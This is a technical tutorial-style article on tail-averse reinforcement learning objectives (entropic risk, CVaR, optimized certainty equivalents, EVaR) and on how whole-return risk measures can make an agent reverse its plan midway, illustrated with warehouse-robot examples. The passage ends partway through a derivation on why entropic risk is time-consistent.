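# Entropic and Optimized-Certainty-Equivalent Objectives for Tail-Averse Reinforcement Learning Agents, and Whether Time Inconsistency Makes Them Unsafe to Deploy

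## What a tail-averse agent is trained to do

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent picks an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces this average with a score that also depends on how the total reward varies around it. An agent is tail-averse when the score gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, the lower tail of the distribution.

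People want tail-averse agents in settings where a good average outcome is not enough. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A milder treatment may be preferable even if most patients do slightly worse on it. Similarly, knowing that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes will not reassure its passengers much.

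### The average and what it leaves out

For example, a warehouse robot might have to carry a crate to a workbench. It loses 1 point per move and gains 12 for delivering the crate. It can go through the aisles, which takes four moves and always works, or along the edge of a loading dock, which takes two moves but carries a 1% chance of falling off on the second. If it falls, it loses 99 points and the run ends.

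This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. An MDP consists of states (where the robot is), actions (where it can try to go), probabilities for the next state, and rewards. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the robot got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. One run from the start to a delivery or a fall is an episode, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it:

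G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that γ can be 1 when the length of the task is known in advance. The robot's errand is short enough to use γ = 1.

The return is always 12 − 4 = 8 by the aisles. The return along the edge is 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The standard objective is the expected return, E[G], which is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 for the edge, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the edge.

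Because averages add, the agent can also calculate this figure by working backwards. Once the robot stands on the edge, the average reward still to come is 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × (−99) = 9.9. Adding the first move's reward of −1 gives 8.9. This backward calculation is the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning relies on. The agent doesn't need to track the rewards the robot has already received, because they add the same amount to every option.

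Over a thousand deliveries, the edge earns about 8,900 points and the aisles earn 8,000, but the robot falls from the edge about ten times. If a fall means a dented crate, the warehouse owner may be content, because the gains from the other runs make up for the damage. Those gains don't make up for an injury if the robot lands on somebody. The expected return per delivery is 8.9 in both cases, and it stays above the aisles' 8 until the return after a fall drops below −190 or the chance of a fall rises above about 1.8%.

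The usual defence of maximising the average is computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. People's actual choices often don't meet those conditions. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls the mean a risk-neutral objective and cites its frequent conflict with human preferences as a reason to look for others.

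### Utility and the certainty equivalent

Economists typically use a utility function u to describe someone who prefers the sure 8. The function turns each return x into a number u(x), its worth to that person, who maximises the average of u(x) instead of the average of x. A risk-averse person has a concave u, a curve that bends downwards, so a large loss lowers the average by more than an equally large gain raises it. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing; the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, and most people take the certain 50.

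A utility figure means little on its own, so it helps to convert it back into points. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain return X is the sure amount that has the same utility as the gamble:

CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

In words: apply u to every possible return, take the average, and find the sure return whose utility equals that average.

Suppose a crude utility counts positive returns at face value and negative ones double, so that u(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and u(x) = 2x for x < 0. The edge then has an average utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 7.9. Its certainty equivalent, the sure return with the same utility, is also 7.9. This is less than the 8 from the aisles, so the robot takes the aisles. If losses counted one and a half times instead, the certainty equivalent would be 8.4 and the robot would still take the edge. A mildly tail-averse agent may therefore run exactly the same risk as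 a neutral one.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to MDPs by maximising the certainty equivalent of the reward under constant risk sensitivity. This objective is now known as entropic risk. Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, developed the wider family of optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), which they introduced in 1986. In an OCE, the decision maker chooses the best sure amount to set aside and applies a utility only to the remainder.

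### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

A sceptic could argue that the robot needs a more accurate penalty for falling rather than a new objective. If a fall is worse than a loss of 99 points, the designer can raise the penalty. This works in the errand as described. Raising the penalty to 199 points lowers the expected return along the edge to 7.9, the same figure that doubling the losses gave.

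A fixed penalty for falling stops working if the robot begins some episodes with points from an earlier job. If it already has 100 points, a fall brings its total to 0, so the utility that doubles losses has no loss to double. The edge then has an expected utility of 108.9, against 108 for the aisles, and the robot should take the edge. With the fixed penalty of 199, however, the edge averages 107.9, so the robot keeps to the aisles. No single penalty gives the right choice both with and without the earlier points, because the reward depends only on the present state and action, while the utility depends on the total.

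*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If two reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the return under one equals the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A concave utility is a nonlinear function of the return, so no per-step reward can reproduce it. The theorem also covers the exponential utility used in entropic risk. Reward already collected doesn't affect choices under that utility, but the exponential of a sum is a product, and per-step rewards can only be added.

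There are two ways round the theorem, but neither helps much. The first is to use a task shaped like a tree, where only one sequence of moves leads to each state. The robot's errand on its own is close to that, which is why changing one charge was enough. But a designer who relies on the tree has to know the environment in detail, and the rewritten reward would produce different behaviour in another building. The second is to require only that the reward make the desired policy optimal. Skalse and Abate grant that some reward function does this for any single fixed policy that makes no random choices. They require more because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That seems the right standard where safety is at stake, since the deployed agent will follow one of those imperfect policies. Rigter's more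 practical objection to large penalties is that they make it hard to tell what the algorithm is ultimately optimising.

### Chance and ignorance

So far we have treated the 1% as a known property of the dock. A designer who doesn't know whether the true figure is 1% or 3% faces another kind of uncertainty. Researchers call uncertainty from the world's randomness aleatoric and uncertainty about its probabilities epistemic. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a biased coin. More flips narrow down the probability of heads, but the next flip remains just as random.

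Tail-averse objectives account for randomness in returns, but they take the probability distribution over returns as given, so any error in that distribution carries over into the score. Suppose the robot learns from 100 recorded crossings of the dock edge. If the true fall rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the recordings contains a fall. The robot then estimates a certain return of 10 along the edge, which has a certainty equivalent of 10 under any utility, so it takes the edge no matter how risk-averse it is. Even at a fall rate of 3%, there is about a 5% chance of recording 100 crossings without a fall. The average return along the edge at that rate is only 6.7, so even a risk-neutral agent that knew this rate would have taken the aisles.

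The objectives give some indirect protection against errors in the model's probabilities. Ben‐Tal and Teboulle connected the OCE to measures of distance between probability distributions. In the form that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give, the OCE is the lowest value, over alternative distributions, of the expected return plus a penalty that grows as the alternative moves away from the model's distribution. An agent that scores well therefore also does tolerably under somewhat worse odds than the model's. But the alternatives can only reweight outcomes that the model already allows, so a fall that has zero probability in the model also has zero probability in every alternative.

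Some researchers have tried to account explicitly for the agent's ignorance of its environment. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that risk-sensitive methods had mostly focused on the environment's randomness. It applies one utility to both kinds of uncertainty in a Bayesian framework, where the agent holds beliefs about which environment it is in. Rigter does something similar with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes.

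### Scoring once or at every step

In an episode of many steps, a risk measure can be applied once, to the total return, or at every step, working backwards, to the value of whatever follows. Papers call the first objective static and the second nested, iterated or dynamic; plainer names are "whole-return" and "recursive". The two give the same answer for the ordinary mean, but not for most risk measures. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely transitions, which makes four equally likely totals. With Rigter's costs converted to returns, the worst two totals are −4 and −2, so CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is −3. Applied recursively, the same measure keeps only the worse transition at each step and gives −4, the total when the worse transition occurs both times. Wang and colleagues treat these as separate objectives and leave the choice between them to the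 user.

The choice also affects what happens when an agent repeats its calculation halfway through an episode. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask whether new information can change how risky the agent judges one thing to be relative to another. A reversal occurs when the agent applies the same objective afresh to the rest of the episode and finds that the choice its plan made for that situation is no longer the best. A robot with the plan "take the edge, but turn back if it is wet" does not reverse when it sees water and turns back, because turning back was part of the plan.

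Such reversals arise when an agent takes a risk measure meant for the whole return and re-applies it midway. Applying a risk measure at every step does not cause them, contrary to common belief. This recursive objective is time-consistent, though it optimises a different quantity from the risk measure of the whole return.

Suppose engineers approve the robot because its plan, followed to the end, has an acceptable tail. If the robot recalculates at every corner and departs from the plan when its later judgement contradicts it, its actual returns follow a distribution that nobody has assessed. It may run a risk that the plan ruled out, or drop a precaution after incurring most of its drawbacks.

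An agent that fixes its policy during training and never recalculates it can't depart from the plan in this way, even if its objective is time-inconsistent. In finance, sticking to the original plan is called precommitment. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) uses the term when comparing two hedging agents, which trade to offset possible losses. One minimises the CVaR of the total cost and precommits, and the other follows a time-consistent strategy.

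## Choosing the objective and its degree of risk aversion

Whether the agent sticks to its plan or recalculates, its designer must first choose which objective it maximises and how heavily that objective weights bad outcomes. The usual candidates are entropic risk, CVaR, and the mean minus a penalty on variance. The first two are OCEs and the third nearly is, so one formula covers most of these options. Throughout, X is the total return of an episode, and the risk measure applies to it once.

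### The general formula

The OCE of X under a utility function u is

OCE(X) = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

In *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Xu, Gao and He (2023) interpret η, the sure amount set aside, as the part of an uncertain income X that a person spends today. The remainder, X − η, arrives later, and the person values it at its expected utility.

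Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz require the function u to be nondecreasing and concave, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. If u has a kink at zero, the slope must be at most 1 on the right and at least 1 on the left.

Because u is concave and passes through zero with slope 1, it lies on or below the line u(t) = t. Hence η + E[u(X − η)] can't exceed η + E[X − η] = E[X], so no gamble scores above its mean. A sure return c scores exactly c, because setting η = c reaches that bound. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score, since η can shift by the same amount. Because u never decreases, a policy that does at least as well as another in every circumstance never scores lower.

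The listed conditions allow u to be minus infinity for some losses. If u is 0 for gains and minus infinity for any loss, the OCE is the worst possible return. Such choices are legitimate as preferences but unworkable as training targets. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn them from samples when the agent applies them recursively.

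### Entropic risk

Take u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, with β > 0. Its slope is exp(−βt), which equals 1 at zero and shrinks as t grows, so the conditions hold. Write M for E[exp(−βX)]. The quantity to maximise becomes

η + (1 − M·exp(βη))/β

Its derivative with respect to η is 1 − M·exp(βη). This is positive for small η and negative for large η, and it crosses zero where exp(βη) = 1/M. The best η is therefore −(1/β) ln M. At that point the second term vanishes and only η remains, so

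ρ_β(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

This is entropic risk, which is also the ordinary certainty equivalent under the same u, so optimising over η changes nothing in this case. Economists call the underlying attitude constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The score approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst return as β goes to infinity.

The robot in the earlier example can earn a certain 8 through the aisles, or take the dock edge for 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. At β = 0.05, the average of exp(−βX) along the edge is 0.99 × 0.6065 + 0.01 × 148.4 = 2.085. Taking the logarithm, 0.735, and dividing by −0.05 gives the edge an entropic value of −14.7. The value is 6.14 at β = 0.02 and 8.02 at β = 0.01. The robot therefore takes the edge at β = 0.01, but the routes tie at about β = 0.0101, and it takes the aisles at any higher β.

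Anyone who copies a value of β from a paper should first check the paper's sign convention. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the literature has no consensus on this convention. In some papers a negative β means risk aversion, and using the same value in a formula with the opposite convention produces an agent that seeks risk.

Entropic risk has a principled justification as well as being convenient. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) considers scores that never rank a better distribution of returns lower and that give two independent gambles together the sum of their separate scores. For bounded returns, the only such scores are entropic certainty equivalents and weighted averages of them across different values of β, with the mean, the minimum and the maximum as limiting cases. An agent with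 such a score can judge one job without knowing what other, unrelated jobs it has running. Whether that is desirable depends on what the returns represent. A robot should avoid a fall that would injure someone just as strongly after a profitable morning, but if the fall would only lead to a repair bill, a robot with large reserves could reasonably avoid it less strongly.

### CVaR and the variance penalty

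CVaR at level τ comes from a utility made of two straight lines, u(t) = min(t/τ, 0). Gains above η count for nothing, and each point of shortfall below η counts 1/τ times. The quantity to maximise is

η − (1/τ) E[max(η − X, 0)]

Raising η by one point adds 1 to the objective and subtracts Pr(X < η)/τ. The objective therefore increases until the probability of a return below η reaches τ, so the best η is the return that cuts off the worst fraction τ of outcomes, called the value at risk (VaR). Subtracting the average shortfall below VaR gives the average return within the worst fraction τ, which is CVaR.

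For the dock edge at τ = 5%, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of falls (1% of all outcomes) and ordinary deliveries (4%), so the cut-off is 10, the return from an ordinary delivery. A fall returns −100, a shortfall of 110, so the score is 10 − (0.01 × 110)/0.05 = −12. Averaging the tail directly gives the same answer, (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = −12.

The variance penalty, E[X] − c·Var(X), is older and easier to explain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) obtains it from the same formula with a quadratic u, which in terms of returns is u(t) = t − ct². The best η is then the mean. But this u decreases for t > 1/(2c), which violates the condition that u never decreases.

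The violation can make the robot give up reward. Suppose a customer tips it 100 points on 1% of its trips through the aisles, so that its returns have a mean of 9 and a variance of 99. With c = 0.025, its score is 9 − 2.5 = 6.5, down from 8 without tips, so the robot would avoid the customer. Entropic risk at β = 0.05, which has approximately the same variance penalty, gives the returns with tips a score of 8.2, which is above 8.

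Flattening the quadratic after its peak, so that u stays at 1/(4c), fixes this. The flattened function is a proper OCE utility, and it values the tipped trips at 8.1. Xu and colleagues list it in their table as the utility for mean-variance, as do several later papers. But its score matches the mean-variance score only if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c), which is 20 points in this example. *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences* (2026) studies where such scores agree with their monotone versions for a wider class. An agent trained with the flattened utility avoids the tipping problem, but strictly speaking it doesn't maximise mean minus variance.

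### The same scores as worst cases

The worst-case form of the OCE, in which altered odds carry a penalty, can now be written out in full. Let P be the model's distribution and Q the one that an imagined adversary puts in its place. Then

OCE(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + E_P[φ(dQ/dP)] }

where dQ/dP is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome, and φ(y) is the maximum over t of u(t) − yt. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, describe a representation of this kind for convex risk measures in general.

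With the exponential utility, the penalty works out as relative entropy divided by β. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P: D(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q/p), summed over the outcomes. The claim is therefore

ρ_β(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + D(Q‖P)/β }

The proof takes a few lines. Define a special distribution Q* that multiplies each probability p by exp(−βx) and divides by M so that everything sums to one: q* = p·exp(−βx)/M. For any other Q, split the logarithm:

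D(Q‖P) = Σ q ln(q/q*) + Σ q ln(q*/p) = D(Q‖Q*) − β E_Q[X] − ln M

Dividing by β and adding E_Q[X] to both sides gives

E_Q[X] + D(Q‖P)/β = −(1/β) ln M + D(Q‖Q*)/β

The first term on the right is entropic risk and doesn't depend on Q. The second is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. So the minimum is entropic risk, and Q* is the adversary's best choice.

Q* shows how cautious a given β is. At β = 0.05, it raises the probability of a fall from the true 1% to 0.01 × 148.4/2.085, or about 71%. Under those odds the edge returns −68.3 on average, and the penalty adds 53.6, for a score of −14.7. At β = 0.01, Q* raises the probability of a fall to only 2.9%.

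Because entropic risk is a minimum, the formula also guarantees that the average return under any other odds Q is at least ρ_β(X) − D(Q‖P)/β. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 3%, but 1% in the designer's model. The relative entropy is then 0.0132, so at β = 0.01 the guaranteed average is 8.02 − 1.32 = 6.7. The actual average at 3% is also 6.7, to one decimal place. The bound is this tight because 3% happens to be close to the adversary's choice.

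CVaR's adversary faces a cruder penalty. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) gives it as zero for any factor between 0 and 1/τ and infinite beyond that, so the adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ without penalty, but no further. At τ = 5% the cap is 20, so the chance of a fall rises from 1% to 20%, and the expected value, 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10, is again −12.

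This form also explains the problem with the variance penalty. Its adversary multiplies each probability by 1 − 2c(x − E[X]), which is negative for returns far above the mean. In the tipping example, the factor for a tipped trip is about −4. This gives the trip a negative weight, which no probability distribution can have and which makes the score fall when the robot receives more.

### Setting β

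β has units: it is one over reward. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove the rule for changing the scale of rewards, which is ρ_β(cX) = c·ρ_{cβ}(X) for a positive constant c. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by 10 and leaves β at 0.01, the agent behaves as it would have at β = 0.1 before, and the robot that used to take the edge now avoids it. A value of β is therefore meaningless without the reward scale beside it. Software that rescales rewards during training can change an agent's caution without anyone having touched the coefficient.

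A common shortcut uses the approximation for small β:

ρ_β(X) ≈ E[X] − (β/2)·Var(X)

This is exact for normally distributed returns, so in that case a designer could decide how many points of average return to give up for a given reduction in variance and calculate β from that. But rare catastrophes make returns far from normally distributed. The edge has a mean return of 8.9 and a variance of 119.8, which gives the following comparison.

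| β | Entropic risk | Mean minus (β/2) × variance | Adversary's chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 2.9% |
| 0.02 | 6.14 | 7.70 | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | −14.7 | 5.91 | 71% |

By β = 0.05 the approximation is off by more than 20 points. It also puts the switch from the edge to the aisles at β = 0.015, about 50% above the true value. The error is fairly safe here, because an agent with the chosen β is more cautious than the designer expected. But the approximation is a poor guide in the cases where people want a tail-averse agent.

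A better anchor is a statement about probability, such as "the return should be T or lower in at most 1% of episodes". The Chernoff bound connects this to β. Whenever X is at or below T, exp(−β(X − T)) is at least 1, so its average is at least the probability of such an outcome:

Pr(X ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(−β(X − T))] = exp(−β(ρ_β(X) − T))

The bound holds for every positive β, and a higher entropic score always tightens it. With T = −100 on the dock edge, the bound on the chance of a fall is 34% at β = 0.01, 12% at β = 0.02 and 1.4% at β = 0.05, compared with a true chance of 1%. A small β may suit mild risk aversion, but the bound it gives for a distant threshold is very loose.

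Since every β gives a valid bound, it makes sense to use the best one. Set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated probability α and solve for T. The result is a return that X falls to or below with probability at most α, and taking the highest such return over all β gives the entropic value at risk (EVaR):

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { ρ_β(X) − ln(1/α)/β }

With EVaR, the user chooses a probability α and the formula determines β. Hau and colleagues prefer EVaR to entropic risk for this reason. EVaR scales in proportion to rewards, and its level has the same meaning as a level of VaR or CVaR. It never exceeds CVaR at the same level, which in turn never exceeds VaR. In the adversarial formulation, EVaR replaces the penalty on relative entropy with a limit of ln(1/α). *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) extends the construction to other measures of distance between distributions.

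EVaR can be much more pessimistic than CVaR. At the 5% level the dock edge has a VaR of 10, a CVaR of −12 and an EVaR of −74.4, with the best β at about 0.053. An engineer who wants a 5% CVaR but optimises EVaR as a stand-in may get a far more cautious robot than intended.

### Computing every optimal policy

In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) present a method that computes the optimal policy for every β at once. The user can then pick among the results, which largely avoids having to choose β in advance.

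This is feasible because the number of policies is finite. Two policies tie at some β when their averages of exp(−βX) are equal. Each average is a finite sum of exponentials in β, and two different sums can be equal at only finitely many points in a bounded range. So the best policy changes only at isolated breakpoints. The robot's errand has one breakpoint for positive β, at 0.0101, and therefore two best policies. In larger problems with randomly drawn rewards and probabilities, a breakpoint almost always changes the action in just one state at one time step, so a small error in β tends to matter little.

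The DOLFIN algorithm works backwards from the last step and keeps the full distribution of returns for each interval of β. In every state it compares the best action with the runner-up. A wide gap guarantees that the best action stays best over some range of β, so the algorithm can jump ahead. Near a breakpoint, where the best action changes, the jumps shrink, and the algorithm takes small fixed steps until it reaches the change. On one test problem, this took up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a uniform grid of the same accuracy.

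Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a shop that sells one product. The shop holds at most ten units, demand is random, and at each of ten steps the manager decides how much to order, paying for orders and storage. A single run produced 20 policies. They calculated the measure they cared about for each policy and kept the best.

One such measure was the chance that profit ends up at or below a quarter of the best achievable average. This chance was 11.1 in 100,000 for the policy that maximised average profit and 1.26 in 100,000 for the best of the 20 policies, almost nine times lower. Choosing β by the Chernoff bound, instead of checking the finished policies directly, gave 2.33 in 100,000, nearly twice the chance for the best policy. The gains were smaller for CVaR. At the 5% level, the best of the 20 scored 32.54, compared with 32.28 for the policy chosen through EVaR and 31.45 for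 the one that maximised average profit.

The list isn't guaranteed to contain the best policy for such a measure. In the shop, a policy that also depends on the profit so far could cut the chance of a very bad result by another factor of 20, to 6.29 in 10 million. The gap was negligible in some problems with sparse rewards. The method also requires a known model with a manageable number of states, and extending it to unknown environments remains future work.

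Even so, the approach seems the right one to imitate, because people are much better at comparing 20 distributions of profit than at judging whether 0.02 is a sensible β. A team without a usable model can train a handful of agents at different values of β and compare their return distributions, although each extra agent requires another training run.

### Setting τ

The CVaR level τ is easier than β to discuss with people outside the field. A level of 5% means scoring by the average over the worst 5% of episodes. The level has no units, and multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the score by 10 without changing any choice. There is no fixed conversion between β and τ. On the dock edge, β = 0.0475 gives the same score as τ = 5%, but if all rewards are multiplied by 10, the matching β is 0.00475.

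It is still easy to set τ badly. Falls make up only a fifth of the robot's worst 5% of outcomes, so a 5% level is less focused on disasters than it sounds. Even a level that sounds very lenient can change behaviour, since the robot prefers the aisles at any τ below 55%.

Training also limits how risk-averse an objective can usefully be. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) settled on a level of 0.3 for a CVaR constraint on simulated walking robots, which was strict enough to avoid violations but left the problem solvable. That is far above the 0.001 relevant to a designer worried about one run in a thousand. Small levels leave few episodes in the tail to learn from, and entropic risk has a similar difficulty at large β. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and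 colleagues, 2026) expresses both difficulties in terms of the steepness of u, which reaches 1/τ for CVaR and grows exponentially in β times the episode length for entropic risk.

The variance penalty also needs tuning, and a larger penalty is not always safer. In an experiment in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), a coefficient of 0.01 made the standard deviation of returns 63% lower than the risk-neutral agent's. A coefficient of 1.0 did worse on both spread and average performance. The best coefficient has no obvious meaning outside that experiment.

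### What each objective misses

CVaR at the 5% level depends only on the worst 5% of outcomes, so it ranks two policies with the same worst 5% equally even if one does far better the rest of the time. It can also stay the same when a bad outcome becomes more likely. Once the chance of a fall reaches 5%, CVaR is −100, and it stays at −100 if the chance rises to 50%.

A less obvious gap concerns the size of the stakes. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, ask whether a score eventually rejects every gamble that can lose money as its stakes grow. CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, does not. Suppose a job earns 30 points with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. Its CVaR at 5% is (−1 + 1.2)/0.05 = 4, so the agent prefers the job to doing nothing. If the stakes are a thousand times larger, the CVaR is 4,000, and the agent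 still prefers the job even though it could lose 100,000 points.

Entropic risk at β = 0.01 accepts the original job, at a value of 27.4, but rejects it once the stakes grow a little more than fourfold. Herdegen and colleagues found that an OCE behaves this way exactly when u(t)/t grows without limit as losses grow and shrinks to zero as gains grow. The exponential utility meets this condition. CVaR's utility does not, because it has a constant slope of 1/τ for losses. EVaR fails too, because any score that scales in proportion to the stakes rejects a gamble either at every size or at none.

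This seems a serious objection to CVaR for an agent whose possible damage has no natural ceiling. It matters much less if the harm from every possible outcome is known and moderate. A designer can also keep CVaR but require it to be acceptable at every level, with a limit that loosens at smaller levels but stays finite. Gains can then no longer offset arbitrarily large losses.

Entropic risk has the opposite weakness, since very large losses can dominate the score. At β = 0.05, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the agent's score to about −724, whatever happens in the other 999,999 cases. The agent then focuses on avoiding an event that the designer may have added to the model with little thought and a probability nobody checked. CVaR at 5% would multiply that probability by at most 20, so the event would barely affect the score.

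Entropic risk can't distinguish between gambles whose loss tails are too heavy. The average of exp(−βX) is finite only if the probability of large losses falls at least about as fast as an exponential curve. Suppose a loss L is always at least 1 point and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The mean loss is 1.5, the variance is 0.75, and CVaR at 5% is about −4.1, but entropic risk is minus infinity for every positive β. A much worse gamble of the same kind would get the same score. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) has to exclude such cases by assumption before it can estimate the score.

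No alternative keeps all the attractive properties when returns have thick tails. Mu and colleagues report that only the plain mean is then both additive and monotone. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) replaces monotonicity with an aversion to greater spread. For returns with a finite variance but not all higher moments bounded, the only objective left is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which can make a robot avoid tips because they add variance.

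In most reinforcement learning problems, each reward has a limit and episodes end, so the return is bounded and entropic risk is finite. But the bound may be arbitrary. If a programmer capped crash damage at 1,000 points only because the simulator needed some number, a large β makes that cap one of the main influences on the agent's behavior. Before choosing a large β, a designer should find out how the simulator's largest penalty was set.

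## How a whole-return objective can reverse its own plan

A small example shows how a reversal happens. A robot's job returns 100 points with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 a fault occurs, and the robot must choose between two repairs. The safe repair always returns 20. The quick fix returns 40 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. The robot's objective is CVaR at the 10% level.

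At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the episodes with a fault. The plan to repair safely therefore scores 20, and the plan to gamble scores 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−60) = 30, so the robot plans to gamble.

Then a fault occurs, and the robot applies CVaR at 10% to the outcomes that are still possible. The safe repair still scores 20. The worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are now all −60, so the gamble scores −60 and the robot chooses the safe repair. It has learned nothing unexpected, since the plan was made for this situation and the gamble's odds have not changed.

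The preference changes because the worst 10% covers different outcomes before and after the fault. At the start, it covers the whole fault branch, so CVaR averages over every outcome there and the plan is risk-neutral within the branch. After the fault, it covers only the worst tenth of the branch. In the worst-case form of CVaR, an adversary can multiply any probability by up to 10. At the start, it uses the full factor to make the fault certain, so it cannot also make the −60 more likely within the branch. Re-applying CVaR after the fault gives the adversary a new factor of 10, which is enough to make the −60 certain.

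The robot plans to gamble at any level above 5%, but after a fault it prefers the gamble only at levels above 50%. It therefore reverses its plan at every level between 5% and 50%, not just when the level matches the chance of a fault.

A reversal can also make an agent take more risk. Suppose an agent maximizes the average of its worst 10% of outcomes, and a coin flip decides whether it receives 0 or gets to choose between 0 and a gamble that pays 11 with probability 0.99 and loses 90 with probability 0.01. Before the flip, a plan to gamble has a 0.5% chance of losing 90, and the rest of its worst 10% of outcomes are zeros. Their average is −4.5, so the agent plans to decline and get 0. If the flip then gives it the choice, the average for the gamble is (0.01 × (−90) + 0.09 × 11)/0.1 = 0.9, and the agent accepts.

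### Time consistency of measures and of plans

Researchers define time consistency both for risk measures and for plans, and the two definitions can disagree.

A family of risk measures gives the return X a score ρₜ(X) at every time t, based on what the agent knows by then. One example is CVaR at 10%, recomputed at each time. The family is time-consistent if, whenever X scores at least as high as Y at time t+1 in every possible state, X also scores at least as high as Y at time t. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, give a version for streams of costs: if two streams are identical up to some later time, and the first will be at least as good from then on, the first should not be worse now.

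CVaR breaks this rule in the fault example. After the first step, the safe plan scores 100 without a fault and 20 with one, while the gambling plan scores 100 and −60. The safe plan never scores lower after the first step, yet at the start it scores 20 and the gambling plan scores 30.

Acciaio and Penner show that the definition is equivalent to a recursion:

ρₜ(X) = ρₜ(ρₜ₊₁(X))

The recursion means that replacing the rest of the episode with its score at time t+1 must leave the score at time t unchanged. At time t+1, ρₜ₊₁(X) is a known amount, so it scores the same as X then. If the family is consistent, the two must also score the same at time t. Conversely, if the recursion holds, a return with higher scores at t+1 can't score lower at t, because ρₜ never falls when its input rises. In the fault example, replacing the gamble with its later score of −60 would change the plan's initial score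 from 30 to −60.

The definition of time consistency for plans is the one that matters for an agent's behaviour. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) state that if a strategy is optimal for the whole problem, the part that remains at any later time should be optimal for the rest of the problem. This definition concerns one plan in one task, whereas the definition for measures covers every possible pair of returns.

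An inconsistent measure can therefore still produce a plan that the agent never reverses. If the safe repair returned 35 instead of 20, it would beat the gamble both at the start (35 against 30) and after the fault (35 against −60). The robot would then keep to its plan, even though the family of measures would be as inconsistent as before.

Even a time-consistent measure doesn't guarantee that every optimal plan stays optimal. For example, scoring by the worst possible return is time-consistent. Suppose a robot with that objective can choose a return of 90 or 100 if no fault occurs. With either choice, the worst case is a fault followed by the safe repair, which returns 20, so a plan to take the 90 is optimal at the start. It stops being optimal once the robot has avoided a fault. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* gives continued optimality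 as a consequence of time consistency. Strictly, that holds for a plan computed backwards from the end, which picks the best action in every state, including states that don't affect the initial score.

### Why entropic risk does not reverse

Entropic risk ranks returns by the average of exp(−βX), with lower being better. For the faulty robot, this average splits into two parts:

E[exp(−βX)] = 0.9·exp(−100β) + 0.1·E[exp(−βX) | fault]

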